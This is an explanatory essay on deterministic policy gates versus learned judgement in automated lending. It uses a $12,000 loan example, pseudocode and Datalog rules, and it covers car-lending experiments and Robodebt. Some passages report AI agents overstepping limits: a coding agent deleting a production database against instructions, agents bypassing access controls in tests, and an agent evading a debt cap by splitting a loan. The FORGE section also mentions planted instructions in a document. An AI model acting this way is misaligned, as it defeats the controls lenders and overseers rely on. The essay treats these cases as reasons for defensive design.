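# Fixed Refusal Rules and Learned Judgement in AI Systems That Make Regulated Decisions

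## How an automated loan decision is made and where it can be stopped

A decision about a person or firm is regulated if the law controls its grounds, procedure or explanation. Examples include granting credit and awarding a public benefit. Lenders have long used computers to help assess credit. *Installment Lending*, a handbook from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), still refers bank examiners to 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text, are newer to lending. They can read an applicant's documents and converse with the applicant. When a lender connects one to its own software so that the model can call a tool that records an approval, the lender has an agent.

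A lender that automates loan decisions has to choose how each step is decided. It can use a deterministic gate, which is code outside the model that checks a proposed action against fixed conditions and always gives the same answer for the same recorded facts. It can rely on learned judgement, which is a decision or recommendation from a trained model, whether a statistical credit model or a language model. Or it can defer the decision by sending the case to a person or back for more information. Most real systems combine these approaches, and the dispute is over how to combine them.

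### From the form to the notice

An applicant for a personal loan fills in a form with their name, address, income, existing debts and the amount they want to borrow. The lender orders a credit report and checks the name against an identity document and the income against payslips or bank statements. Every later step depends on the resulting record, which contains fields such as verified monthly income.

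Eligibility rules usually come next. A rule engine is software that holds a list of conditions and applies each one to the fields of the record. For example, it checks whether the amount is within the product's limit and whether debt payments take too large a share of income. The engine returns pass or fail on each condition and does not estimate overall risk.

A statistical credit model produces that estimate. The OCC describes credit scorecards as numerical measures of a borrower's risk, built on models that predict performance and the probability of default. Such a model weighs many facts together, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from US lenders, states that no one risk factor determines the recommendation of its automated underwriting system, Desktop Underwriter. Under a hard cap, however, one failed condition is enough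 for a refusal.

The system then uses the risk estimate to price the loan. The OCC warns that a rate too high for the risk drives off safer customers, who have cheaper options, and leaves the lender with people who will accept almost any rate. It also warns that a rate too low can bring in more applications than the bank can handle. The system then approves the application, declines it or refers it to a person. A US lender that turns an applicant down must send an adverse action notice with specific reasons.

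Quirini, Guerra and Mariani describe a full design for household credit decisions in *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes*. A trained model scores the chance of default or early delinquency. An affordability block combines ratios such as debt to income with groupings of customer behaviour. Binary rules flag problems in the applicant's history with the bank and the credit bureau, and a profitability calculation projects repayments, recoveries after default and the cost of capital. Together, these components produce a result of green (approve), red (reject) or yellow (manual review). The design therefore combines rules and learned scores before it uses a language model, which is the last step. The language model retrieves passages of law and bank policy, checks the decision against them and writes an explanation, without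 altering the logic that produced the decision. If it finds too little material to support an answer, it abstains and flags the case for human review.

Other designs give the language model a different job. Lending Agent's *Safety overview* describes a demonstration of consumer credit broking (not a live lender) in which the model talks to the customer and gathers information, while a fixed engine decides eligibility, price and approval. By contrast, in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, the model is prompted to act as the underwriter, deciding whether to approve the loan and assigning a rate tier from 1 to 5. One variant also lets the model request one more piece of information before it gives its provisional decision.

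### A $12,000 loan that misses the cap by two points

Suppose an applicant wants $12,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, or 1% a month. The standard formula for a level monthly payment is

payment = amount × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the monthly rate and n the number of months. It gives $398.57, or about $399. The applicant already pays $1,700 a month on other debts and earns $5,000 a month, so debt would take $2,099 of $5,000, which is 42% of income. The lender's written policy sets a cap of 40%.

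At this income the cap leaves $2,000 for all debt payments and so $300 for the new loan. Several changes would bring the application under it:

- The applicant could borrow about $9,030 instead of $12,000.
- The applicant could take 60 months instead of 36. The payment falls to $267 and the ratio to 39.3%, though total interest rises from about $2,350 to about $4,020.
- The applicant could document roughly $250 more of monthly income.

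A lower interest rate would not be enough. Even at zero interest the payment would be $333 and the ratio 40.7%.

### Where a block can sit

A lender can run a check before the model, using only the record and the request. This suits conditions like a missing identity document or an amount above the product's maximum. The check takes little computation and avoids running the model on applications that would be refused whatever its output. But some conditions depend on terms that haven't been set yet. The debt ratio depends on the payment, which depends on the rate, which depends on the credit model. An early check could still stop the application in the $12,000 case, because the ratio would exceed the cap at any interest rate. With existing payments of $1,650, the ratio would be 39.7% at zero interest and 41% at 12%, so the lender could not tell whether the loan met the cap until the rate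 was set.

The check can instead sit between the model's proposal and the action. When the agent proposes a tool call, such as recording an approval of $12,000 at 12% over 36 months, all the terms are set, and a gate evaluates the call before it executes. *NOMOS* (2026) builds a gate at this point that takes its facts from the results other tools return, not from the model's account of the case. Lending Agent also puts fixed code here. Three rules determine whether the system records a customer's consent, presents a pre-contract document and runs the credit decision, and they override any model output that conflicts with them.

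A check can also come after the action, when a program or an auditor examines recorded approvals and reverses or reports the bad ones. This check can use facts that arrived after the action, but by then the lender may have told the applicant yes or paid out the money. How much the check can still prevent depends on which action it follows, since a loan passes through several. There may be days between a recorded approval and the release of funds when someone can still stop the loan.

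### What a gate does with the case, and what a model might do

The gate belongs between the proposal and the action. It uses the loan's amount, rate and term, along with the applicant's existing payments and income, to calculate that debt payments would take 41.97% of income. That exceeds the 40% limit, so the gate blocks the call that would record the approval. It gives the same result whenever the figures are the same. The applicant's eleven years with one employer don't affect the result unless someone has written a condition about length of employment. If the income field is empty, a gate that fails closed also blocks the action, because it cannot complete the check.

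A language model could instead be given the file and the same cap, written as a sentence in its instructions. It might compute 42% and propose a decline, ask for proof of further income, or suggest a 60-month term. It might also approve the loan, either because it left out the new payment and got 34%, or because it treated a strong credit history as a reason to allow two points over the cap. This list does not estimate how often each outcome would happen.

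Real loan files produce related errors. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank in which a language model checked 11 corporate loan applications against rules drawn from the bank's written lending policy. The files contained 13 known policy exceptions, which are departures the bank may permit if staff document them, and the model flagged 11. In one of the two misses, the model identified that the exception applied but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, the file listed covenants (a borrower's promises, such as keeping a financial ratio above some level) from a previous loan, and the model could not tell whether they belonged to the old loan or the new one.

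One miss concerned the purpose of the check and the other concerned what a passage in the file referred to, so neither was an arithmetic error. A gate would not easily have avoided the second problem either, because it would need a field listing the covenants on the new loan, and a person or model would have to read the file to fill it in.

### Refusal and decline

When a gate blocks the $12,000 approval, the system has stopped an action, but the case is still undecided. This refusal differs from a decline, which is a decision against the applicant and is itself a regulated act.

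Fannie Mae's *B3-2-06, Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023) covers mortgage loans that satisfy the credit risk assessment but fail the eligibility requirements. The lender should check the data for accuracy, look for information that the submission left out, and resubmit the loan. Fannie Mae gives the example of a borrower who documents additional income to lower the debt-to-income ratio. If the loan still comes back ineligible, the lender may underwrite it manually under stated conditions. For the $12,000 loan, a clerk might find $300 a month of steady overtime that the record omitted, which would lower the ratio to 39.6% and let the approval pass the same gate.

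All of this depends on someone reviewing the blocked case. If the lender's software converts every block into a decline, the cap has in effect determined the outcome, and the lender owes the applicant a notice. If nobody acts, the applicant gets neither a loan nor the reasons for not getting one. Stopping an approval leaves the applicant without credit, just as a decline does, so it isn't safe in the way that stopping an agent from deleting a file is. High volume makes the problem worse. The OCC notes that a surge in applications can overwhelm a bank's capacity to make decisions and lead to violations of the rules on adverse action notices.

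A gate that covers only approvals would not stop an agent from wrongly declining an applicant at 38%. To catch that error, the lender would need another gate, with its own conditions, on the tool that records declines.

### Repeatable output and fixed rules

An engineer can often make a language model give the same answer to the same file every time by turning off random sampling, or fixing the seed that drives it, and keeping the hardware and software the same. The model is still judging, so its answer may change if the file changes in a way that the policy treats as irrelevant, such as a reordered list or a heartfelt letter from the applicant. The letter cannot change the result of a gate that takes only five numbers as input.

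*Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the order in which a prompt listed the available actions. As a check, the experimenters replaced the language models with three simple policies that discarded the lines containing the order. Every result was identical to the last bit across all six orders. This was mainly a test of the set-up, since the results had to match if the software worked. But one of the policies also made a random draw from a fixed seed, and its results repeated as exactly as the others', so exact repetition is weak evidence about what kind of process produced an answer.

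In the Erste Bank prototype, a language model extracts rules from 90 policy paragraphs. Voboril ran this step five times, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had flagged as critical. These consistent results still depended on the model's judgement about which paragraphs impose a requirement on a loan application. Staff can inspect and correct the saved rules, which is an improvement over leaving the policy as prose. But the model then applies each rule to the file, so the final verdict remains learned judgement, even though it is based on a written rule. To make the 40% cap a gate, code rather than the model has to compare the two numbers.

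### Two kinds of error

Consistency does not make a gate right. It can block an approval that the policy permits, which is a false refusal, or let through one that the policy forbids, which is a missed violation. Variations on the $12,000 loan fill all four cells:

| | Gate blocks the approval | Gate lets the approval through |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy permits it** | False refusal. The record omits $300 of steady overtime, so the gate computes 42% when the true ratio is 39.6%. | Correct. The applicant takes 60 months and the ratio is 39.3%. |
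| **Policy forbids it** | Correct. The record is accurate and the ratio is 42%. | Missed violation. The record omits $200 of existing payments, so the gate computes 38% when the true ratio is 42%. |

In both error cells, the system calculates correctly from an incorrect record. A badly written rule can cause the same two errors even when the record is correct.

Missed violations are easier to count than false refusals because an auditor can find a forbidden loan on the lender's books, but a wrongly refused loan never appears there. The Erste Bank evaluation had a similar problem, although its prototype only flags findings for a reviewer and blocks nothing. Of 396 rule checks, 106 returned a result other than compliant. Voboril reports that the system tends to over-flag and considers this preferable to overlooking violations. Checking whether every flag was correct would have taken too much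 expert time, so the evaluation examined only selected findings. It therefore reports how many known exceptions the system missed (2 of 13) but not how often it raised false alarms. Even the list of 13 is incomplete, because the model also found exceptions that earlier reviewers had not marked, including missing collateral.

### How far lenders let AI decide in 2026

Some consumer lending already runs with almost no staff involvement. Upstart (2026), a US lending marketplace that supplies AI credit models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported 558,014 loans in the second quarter of 2026 and classed 91% of loans as fully automated. For personal loans, this means the company needed no human involvement from the first rate request to final funding. For car loans and home equity lines, it covers only the steps up to approval, partly because some jurisdictions require a person to act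 before the money is paid out. The percentage also covers only loans that Upstart's marketplace made. Only 19.7% of rate inquiries became loans, and neither figure shows whether the system turned the other people down or they walked away.

Elsewhere AI mostly prepares decisions. First Internet Bank uses agents for compliance review of small-business loan applications, which cuts the time required by 87%, from 8–10 hours to less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). In mortgages, one vendor's agent generates a pre-approval letter for a named buyer and amount from a single prompt, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026). A fully automated mortgage is probably further off. Finkelstein (2026), in *Wither AI*, reports that laws and regulators still look for a person to hold responsible.

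*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. In the survey, 82% said their organisations already use generative AI for decision-making, 41% reported using agentic AI, and 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. The adoption figures deserve some caution because SAS and Microsoft sell such systems, and "use for decision-making" could cover anything from drafting a memo to approving a loan. The answers about controls are perhaps more credible because they are less flattering to the banks. Among respondents, 42% had no defined way to shut off a model that crosses preset boundaries, and only 18% had fully operational governance processes for AI.

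## The case for giving fixed rules the final say

When a lender writes its 40% cap into a language model's instructions, the same model interprets the cap, applies it to the file and checks whether its own proposal complies. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), a study of automated financial decisions, describes a model in this position as one that "self-interprets" the policy. The cap is then only advisory, because nothing outside the model enforces it. If the model treats eleven years with one employer as a reason to allow two points over the cap, the approval goes through.

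People who want fixed rules to have the final say argue that the power to approve a loan should lie outside the model. GOLDAi's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It would let a model help prepare a request, but the model "must not be able to manufacture the authority that makes the request executable." Malka Sprung, the company's founder, distinguishes a recommendation, which staff are free to ignore, from a determination, which is the institution's own decision that an action may proceed. Better training and closer monitoring make good recommendations more likely, but on this view they never turn one into a determination. A person can make a determination, but not by approving whatever the model suggests.

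This argument would still hold if AI improved greatly, because it doesn't depend on models being unreliable. For the same reason, it gives little indication of whether fixed rules improve decisions. That is a separate, empirical question, since a bank could assign authority correctly and still make worse loans.

### Instructions and enforcement

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, makes the more practical argument that developers should not leave a policy to the prompt when code could enforce it. She calls this mistake "Pretty Please" enforcement. She sorts policies by how exactly they are defined, and enforcement by whether it is hard (deterministic code) or soft (a model that may or may not comply). Code can enforce a list of forbidden words because the list is exact, but "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy and needs a trained model. In her main example, a coding agent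 deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything, a failure that ordinary access controls could have prevented.

Attackers can defeat such instructions with planted text, but agents also go wrong without any attacker. Baracaldo cites tests in which agents took dangerous actions, such as bypassing access controls, in 64.7% of runs with a simulated error like a missing file. Those tests did not involve lending, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often an agent would breach a debt cap. Training a model on the policy reduces the risk, but she considers even a well-trained model only one layer of protection and advises against having a model guard itself. The prompt is still useful because an agent that knows about the 40% cap should propose fewer loans above it, leaving the gate less to block.

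Under her recommendation, the cap would go in code because enforcing it means comparing two numbers. Security practice is moving the same way. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) reports that industry control frameworks now require application logic or a policy engine, not the model, to enforce access decisions.

Some advocates of this position sell products based on it. GOLDAi has a prototype, and Sprung discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent, and claims no comparative results. AngelAi, a mortgage technology vendor, says in National Mortgage Professional's *The Mortgage Industry's AI Reality Check* that its system has passed more than 80 audits with no loan defects. This sales claim doesn't separate the effect of fixed rules from that of everything else the company does. Baracaldo is a researcher at IBM, and some of the tools she mentions favourably are IBM's own.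 The vendors' documents help explain how gates work but are weak evidence that lenders who use gates do better.

### How a gate works

The lender's software holds the agent's proposed tool call while the gate looks up the facts it needs in records written by trusted tools, such as a credit bureau's report or a payroll service's reply. It doesn't use anything the agent has said about the applicant. It evaluates its conditions and then allows the call, blocks it with a reason, or defers the case. In pseudocode, the 40% cap might look like this:

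```
on proposed call record_approval(applicant, amount, rate, months):

    income   = verified_monthly_income(applicant)    # payroll service
    existing = existing_monthly_payments(applicant)  # credit bureau

    if income is missing or income <= 0:
        return DEFER("INC-1: income not verified")
    if existing is missing:
        return DEFER("DEBT-1: no credit report")

    payment = level_payment(amount, rate, months)
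    ratio   = (existing + payment) / income

    if ratio > 0.40:
        return BLOCK("DTI-40: debt payments exceed 40% of income")
    return ALLOW
```

For the $12,000 loan the ratio is 41.97%, so the gate returns BLOCK and names DTI-40. With a 60-month term it returns ALLOW.

The income check has to come first. If the code used the applicant's stated income whenever the verified figure was missing, someone who claimed $5,500 a month would pass at 38.2%. The rule defers such a case because the applicant or a clerk can supply the missing payslip. Nothing is approved in the meantime, so the gate still fails closed.

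The agent does supply the amount, rate and term, but these describe the proposed loan, not the applicant, and the gate's answer covers only a loan with those values. GOLDAi recommends that the system carrying out the action check the permission's scope and expiry. Otherwise an agent could get permission for a 60-month loan and then record a 36-month one.

Other gates can defer, escalate or decline a case. Those in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* defer a case before the model runs if the record's completeness score is below 0.15. If the score is below 0.3, they override whatever the model decided and defer. They escalate requests above $1 million that have a risk score over 0.7. If a case has a sanctions flag and a risk score over 0.9, they decline it outright, which goes further than refusing an action because it decides the case.

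*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), which calls this arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", adds that a rule can narrow what the model may propose. A lender's gate could return $9,030 as the most the applicant can borrow over 36 months, and the agent could then propose a new loan within that limit.

If the gate blocks a decision that a model approves, the block stands. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) states the rule as "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse." Under this rule, a credit model could turn down an applicant at 35% but could not approve one at 42%.

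### Checking every action

The idea comes from computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Another is to keep the checking mechanism small and simple. They reasoned that people normally don't try to break into a system they're using, so everyday use won't reveal holes in the checks. Someone has to find them by inspecting the code line by line, which is feasible only if there isn't much code.

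Complete mediation is difficult in a bank because an approval can reach the loan system by many routes. GOLDAi lists programming interfaces, batch jobs, message queues, vendor connections and staff workarounds. If the agent holds a password for the loan database, it can write the approval directly and bypass the cap. The submission therefore recommends that agents hold no credentials for systems that carry out regulated actions, and that bank examiners try to bypass the gate instead of just reviewing a diagram of it.

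Lending Agent's *Fail-safe state machine* describes a small mechanism. The demonstration's three rules fit in a single short file, which runs after each turn. The model can only attach tags to its replies, such as one indicating that the customer has acknowledged a consent. The application stays where it was if a tag is garbled or arrives out of order, or if the software crashes. According to the documentation, reviewers can read the whole file and confirm that there is no fourth way for the application to move forward. But they would have to verify considerably more than the three rules, including the code that parses the tags and the code that handles the chat. The engine that decides eligibility is also separate from that file.

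Saltzer and Schroeder also advised denying access unless a rule permits it. They reasoned that a mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which people quickly notice. That is plausible when an employee is locked out of a file, but a wrongly refused loan doesn't appear on the lender's books, so the mistake could last for years.

### Rules that depend on earlier events

The cap as written checks each call separately, so an agent could evade it by splitting the loan. Suppose the agent records a $9,000 loan, which passes at just under 40%, and a $3,000 loan the next day. If the first loan isn't on the credit report yet, the gate computes 36% for the second and allows it. Together the two loans cost the applicant $399 a month, the same as the single loan the gate blocked.

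*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FORGE that can enforce rules about earlier events. FORGE treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything. It records every message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph, and links each event to the later ones it may have influenced. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE holds the action until the graph includes everything that led up to it. FORGE then evaluates the policy using facts about the action, the identity behind the request and the linked events.

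Policies are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. One of the team's examples blocks a protected call unless there is an approval for it:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". A lender could use the same notation to stop the split loan:

```
Deny(a) :- RecordsApproval(a, person),
           EarlierApproval(e, person),
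           not OnCreditReport(e).
```

This rule blocks a new approval for anyone who has an earlier approval that is not yet on their credit report.

Datalog rules can also follow a chain of influence of any length. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a vendor's document containing planted instructions, then reads a confidential file, then tries to email someone outside the company. None of these steps is forbidden on its own. Their policy labels the document as untrusted and the file as confidential, and passes each label to every event that depends on the labelled item, directly or through other events. It denies any outside email that carries both labels. In lending, a similar rule could block an approval if the income figure depended only on a document the applicant had uploaded.

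If one rule denies an action and another allows it, the denial wins. If no rule applies, FORGE uses the operator's default. The default matters because Datalog treats a fact absent from the record as false. Under the approval rule, a missing approval blocks the action, as a lender would want, but under the email rule, a missing "confidential" label lets the email out. A lender that wants gaps in the record to stop actions should probably make blocking the default and write rules for what to allow.

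FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies will never run, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and the facts it supplies faithfully describe what happened. A missing link in the graph can hide a violation, and an unnecessary link can cause a needless block. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the policy itself, which can arise when a language model translates it from prose. Rules about history also require the lender to trust more code, including the recording software and the Datalog engine, so they lose some of the simplicity that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted.

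### What an auditor can check

Suppose an examiner asks two years later why the system blocked the $12,000 approval. The record contains five numbers, the name DTI-40 and the version of the rule in force that day. The examiner can run that version on those numbers and get 41.97% again. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that policy checks have to be deterministic because otherwise the same events could lead to a block on one run and an approval on the next, and nobody could verify the log.

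Because each block is recorded with the rule that caused it, the lender can also find other cases affected by a mistake. If it discovers that DTI-40 wrongly excluded overtime pay, it can search for every applicant the rule blocked. It has to keep old versions of its rules to do this, since the current version may give a different result.

Reproducing a decision by a hosted language model is much harder. According to *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026), the model's outside supplier can update it at any time, so a bank may be unable to reproduce its past decisions even if it has changed nothing in its own systems. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which studies agents in credit pipelines, lists what a lender would need to reproduce a decision: fixed versions of the model and its sampling settings, a record of what every tool returned, and a standard set of prompts for checking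 the model's behaviour.

The mortgage industry has begun to worry about inconsistent AI behaviour. Lee (2026), in *AI models drift. Do mortgage companies understand the risk?*, warns that changes in model behaviour could lead to poor loan decisions and damaged reputations. Chang (2026), in the opinion column *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model*, argues that variable outputs and layers of vendors can leave lenders unable to reconstruct why they turned a borrower down. Lenders may also struggle to defend against repurchase claims, in which a company that bought a mortgage demands that the lender take it back because it didn't meet the promised standards. According to HousingWire, which published the column, Chang is associate director of a financial technology program at Duke University and principal of an advisory firm.

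The audit argument is strongest against hosted language models, because a lender can freeze a statistical scorecard that it runs itself and get the same scores years later. Even with a gate, only part of the process may be reproducible. In *VerifiQuant* (2026), a design for financial calculations, a language model chooses a formula and extracts the values from text, and code does the calculation. Rerunning the code on the stored values gives exactly the same result, but a fresh run from the original text may not follow the same steps. Similarly, an examiner can confirm that the five numbers give 41.97%, but not that a model would read the same income from the payslip a second time.

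### When the recorded facts are wrong

One objection is that a gate relies on the record even when its data is false. *VerifiQuant* acknowledges that its checks pass a wrong value that is within the permitted bounds. For example, a model might misread a $5,000 payslip as $5,500, which no sensible range check would flag. The ratio would then fall to 38.2% and the gate would allow the loan.

Supporters of gates reply that a system should keep track of where each fact came from. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that code computes directly from system records, such as whether a required approval is outstanding, from facts that a language model extracts from text. The model can only choose values for the extracted facts from a fixed set, and it doesn't decide whether the action goes ahead. GOLDAi warns that "a model-generated field is not automatically a fact" and recommends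 recording whether each item was asserted, retrieved, calculated, inferred or confirmed by a person. A lender could use such labels to defer any application whose income figure comes only from a model's reading until someone checks the figure against the applicant's bank deposits.

Some rules have to rely on what people say. In one of FORGE's tests, an airline's cancellation policy depends on the customer's reason for cancelling, so the system has to take the reason from the conversation.

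The reply seems adequate as a defence of using gates rather than handing the whole decision to a model, since a forged payslip could deceive the model too. But a model that reads the payslip might notice mismatched fonts, which a gate that receives five numbers can't detect. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also cautions that a deterministic rule can still be wrong. A bad rule repeats its error in every case it covers, as Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme did.

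### Policies with no exact test

Many terms in lending policy, such as "reasonable ability to repay", don't reduce to a comparison of numbers. A lender can substitute a debt cap, but the cap measures something narrower. An applicant who earns $5,000 a month and spends 42% of it on debt has $2,900 left. One who earns $2,000 and spends 38% has $1,240. A cap set between those percentages blocks the first loan and allows the second, although the first applicant may well be better able to repay.

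Baracaldo largely accepts this objection. She recommends code only where the policy has an exact definition, and considers soft enforcement the right choice for fuzzy policies. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also keeps a model to review meaning, and lists three failure modes for which it has no deterministic remedy. GOLDAi would send a person the cases that depend on broad principles or involve unfamiliar circumstances. It considers code better suited to documentation requirements, filing deadlines, eligibility conditions and approval limits.

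These answers limit what the final say means. A gate can block an approval above 40%, but an applicant at 38% has met only one condition, and a person or model still has to judge whether they can repay. It is unknown how much of a bank's decision-making fixed rules could cover, and GOLDAi suggests measuring this on real banking workflows. If the share is small, gates would enforce the outer limits, and people and models would make most of the decisions.

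## The case for learned judgement, and what happens when a rule is wrong

The 40% cap depends on a figure for monthly income, and some applicants don't have a single figure. Take a roofer who earns $8,000 a month from May to October and $2,000 a month from November to April. Five years of tax returns and bank statements show the same pattern. The roofer pays $1,500 a month on existing debts and wants the loan from the earlier example, $12,000 over 36 months at $399 a month. The gate's answer depends on how the lender turns the payslips into a monthly figure:

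| Definition of monthly income | Income | Debt ratio | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of last three payslips, applying in March | $2,000 | 95% | Blocks |
| Average of last three payslips, applying in September | $8,000 | 24% | Allows |
| Average of last 12 months | $5,000 | 38% | Allows |

The gate calculates correctly in every row, but whoever wrote the code that looks up verified income had to choose a definition and may not have considered roofers. People who favour learned judgement argue that this happens all the time because nobody can write conditions that fit every applicant. They would have a trained model weigh the whole file instead.

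### Unsettled terms and clear rules that misfire

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why rules leave some cases unclear. In his 1958 essay "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals", he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general terms have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave two reasons why lawmakers can't avoid such cases. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Someone who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have weighed quiet against a child's fun with an electric toy car.

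A salaried employee is in the core of "monthly income", and the roofer is in the penumbra. Hart thought that in the penumbra, a judge has to make a choice the rule doesn't determine. Code makes this choice less noticeable. A judge deciding whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle can see that the case is hard, but a program that averages three winter payslips returns $2,000 and continues. The lender can avoid this only if someone anticipates irregular income and writes a condition that defers those applications.

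In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer described a different problem, which arises even when everyone agrees on what a rule covers. A rule relies on a generalisation that serves some purpose. For example, a restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to bother customers. The ban covers too much, because it keeps out a well-trained guide dog, and too little, because it does nothing about a customer who shouts.

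Suppose the lender settles the roofer's case by defining monthly income as the average of the last 12 months. An office worker who earned $5,000 a month for a year and lost the job last week still counts as earning $5,000, so the cap can allow a loan it should block. A nurse who finished training and started work four months ago at $6,000 a month counts as earning only $2,000. If the nurse already pays $800 a month on student loans, the new loan brings the ratio to 60% and the cap blocks it, even though the combined payments are only 20% of the nurse's current pay. The lender could write an exception for new jobs, but then it has to decide how many months make a job established, and the exception will give the wrong result for someone else.

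In Schauer's account, a rule works as a rule only if people follow it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose in the case at hand. He thought there could be good reasons to accept some wrong results, since rules make decisions predictable, save effort and limit the power of people who might use discretion badly. A rule that errs in known ways can therefore lead to fewer mistakes overall than a judge would make, if the judge is unreliable enough.

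A good judge would notice that the roofer can repay only by saving in summer, because debt payments would take $1,899 of each month's $2,000 income in winter. Even the 12-month average doesn't show this. A loan officer or a language model could check whether the roofer's bank balance climbs by October and lasts until May. A statistical credit model could take those savings into account only if its data included something like the lowest balance of the past year. If its only income field held the last three payslips, it would start from the same misleading $2,000 as the gate.

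### Machines and people in car lending

Car lending provides good evidence that machines can make better credit decisions than people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) analysed a randomised experiment at a top-ten US auto lender that buys loans from car dealerships. The lender launched an automated underwriting system in 2013 and ran it alongside its human underwriters. Each application had a 50% chance of going to the machine. About 2 million applications entered the experiment and about 140,000 became loans.

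In a 2021 presentation, Jansen and colleagues reported a 26.4% profit on human-underwritten loans. Machine-underwritten loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower. But their interest rates were 0.44 points higher, so some of the extra profit probably came from charging borrowers more.

In this experiment, people and the machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. A loan counted as more complex when it was harder to predict whether it would default. This result contradicts what many people expect, which is that human judgement matters most in difficult cases.

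They also found that underwriters exploited a fixed rule. For high-risk borrowers, loans above 125% of the car's value required an exception and a higher interest rate. Underwriters compete with other lenders for each loan, and just below 125% they could offer a risky borrower an attractive price. The loans they made in that range went to riskier borrowers at lower rates. After 36 months, the machine's loans just below the cutoff had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. In Schauer's terms, the rule covered too little, because it left out risky loans just below the cutoff.

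This experiment supports automation over people more than it supports trained models over hand-written rules. Part of the machine's advantage came from having no incentive to win the auction, and a hand-written formula would have shared that advantage. Jansen and colleagues describe the system as "algorithmic underwriting", a term that covers both hand-written criteria and trained models. The experiment also measured default only on loans that the lender made, so it can't show how many good borrowers the machine or the people turned away.

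Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, estimated that adopting automated credit scoring raised a large auto finance company's profits by roughly $1,000 a loan. About half the benefit came from screening out high-risk borrowers and half from offering more generous loans to low-risk ones. A debt cap can screen out some high-risk borrowers, but it gives the lender no reason to offer low-risk borrowers more.

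In an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2014), an economist argued that loan officers added value despite their biases, even alongside an automated model with more than 700 data points on each borrower, though credit models have had over a decade to improve since then. Khoei points out that some lenders still rely mainly on people and asks why they hold back if automation is so profitable. One possible reason is that a model trained on past borrowers may misjudge new ones after a shock like the COVID-19 pandemic. That risk doesn't clearly favour fixed rules, because a lender that chose its 40% cap by looking at past defaults would face the same problem.

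### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt is the best-known example of a government applying a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used it to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes the process:

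1. The department took a person's employment income for the year from tax office records.
2. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they hadn't under-reported.
5. If the person didn't show this, it demanded repayment.

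Suppose a student can receive A$500 a fortnight in benefits, and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. (Real benefit rates were more complicated.) The student has no work for 13 fortnights and claims the full benefit. For the other 13, the student earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. The student reports everything accurately, and the employer tells the tax office that it paid A$26,000 over the year.

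The student's earnings average A$1,000 a fortnight over the 26 fortnights. The system therefore treats the student as having earned that amount in each fortnight on benefits, which cuts the entitlement by A$400 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this creates a debt of A$5,200, plus a 10% penalty of A$520, although the student owes nothing.

The same calculation can miss a real overpayment. If someone earned A$2,000 in one fortnight, reported nothing and collected the full benefit, they received A$500 too much. Over a year the earnings average A$77 a fortnight, which is below the A$200 threshold, so the system finds no debt.

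Averaging income makes sense for the roofer's loan, where the lender wants to know about repayment over three years, but it was a bad way to assess benefits because entitlement depended on each fortnight separately. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, noted in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuited to students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

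### Why it was unlawful and how long it lasted

The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains that the Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people received support when they had little or no work. An annual average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not establish on its own that they owed anything.

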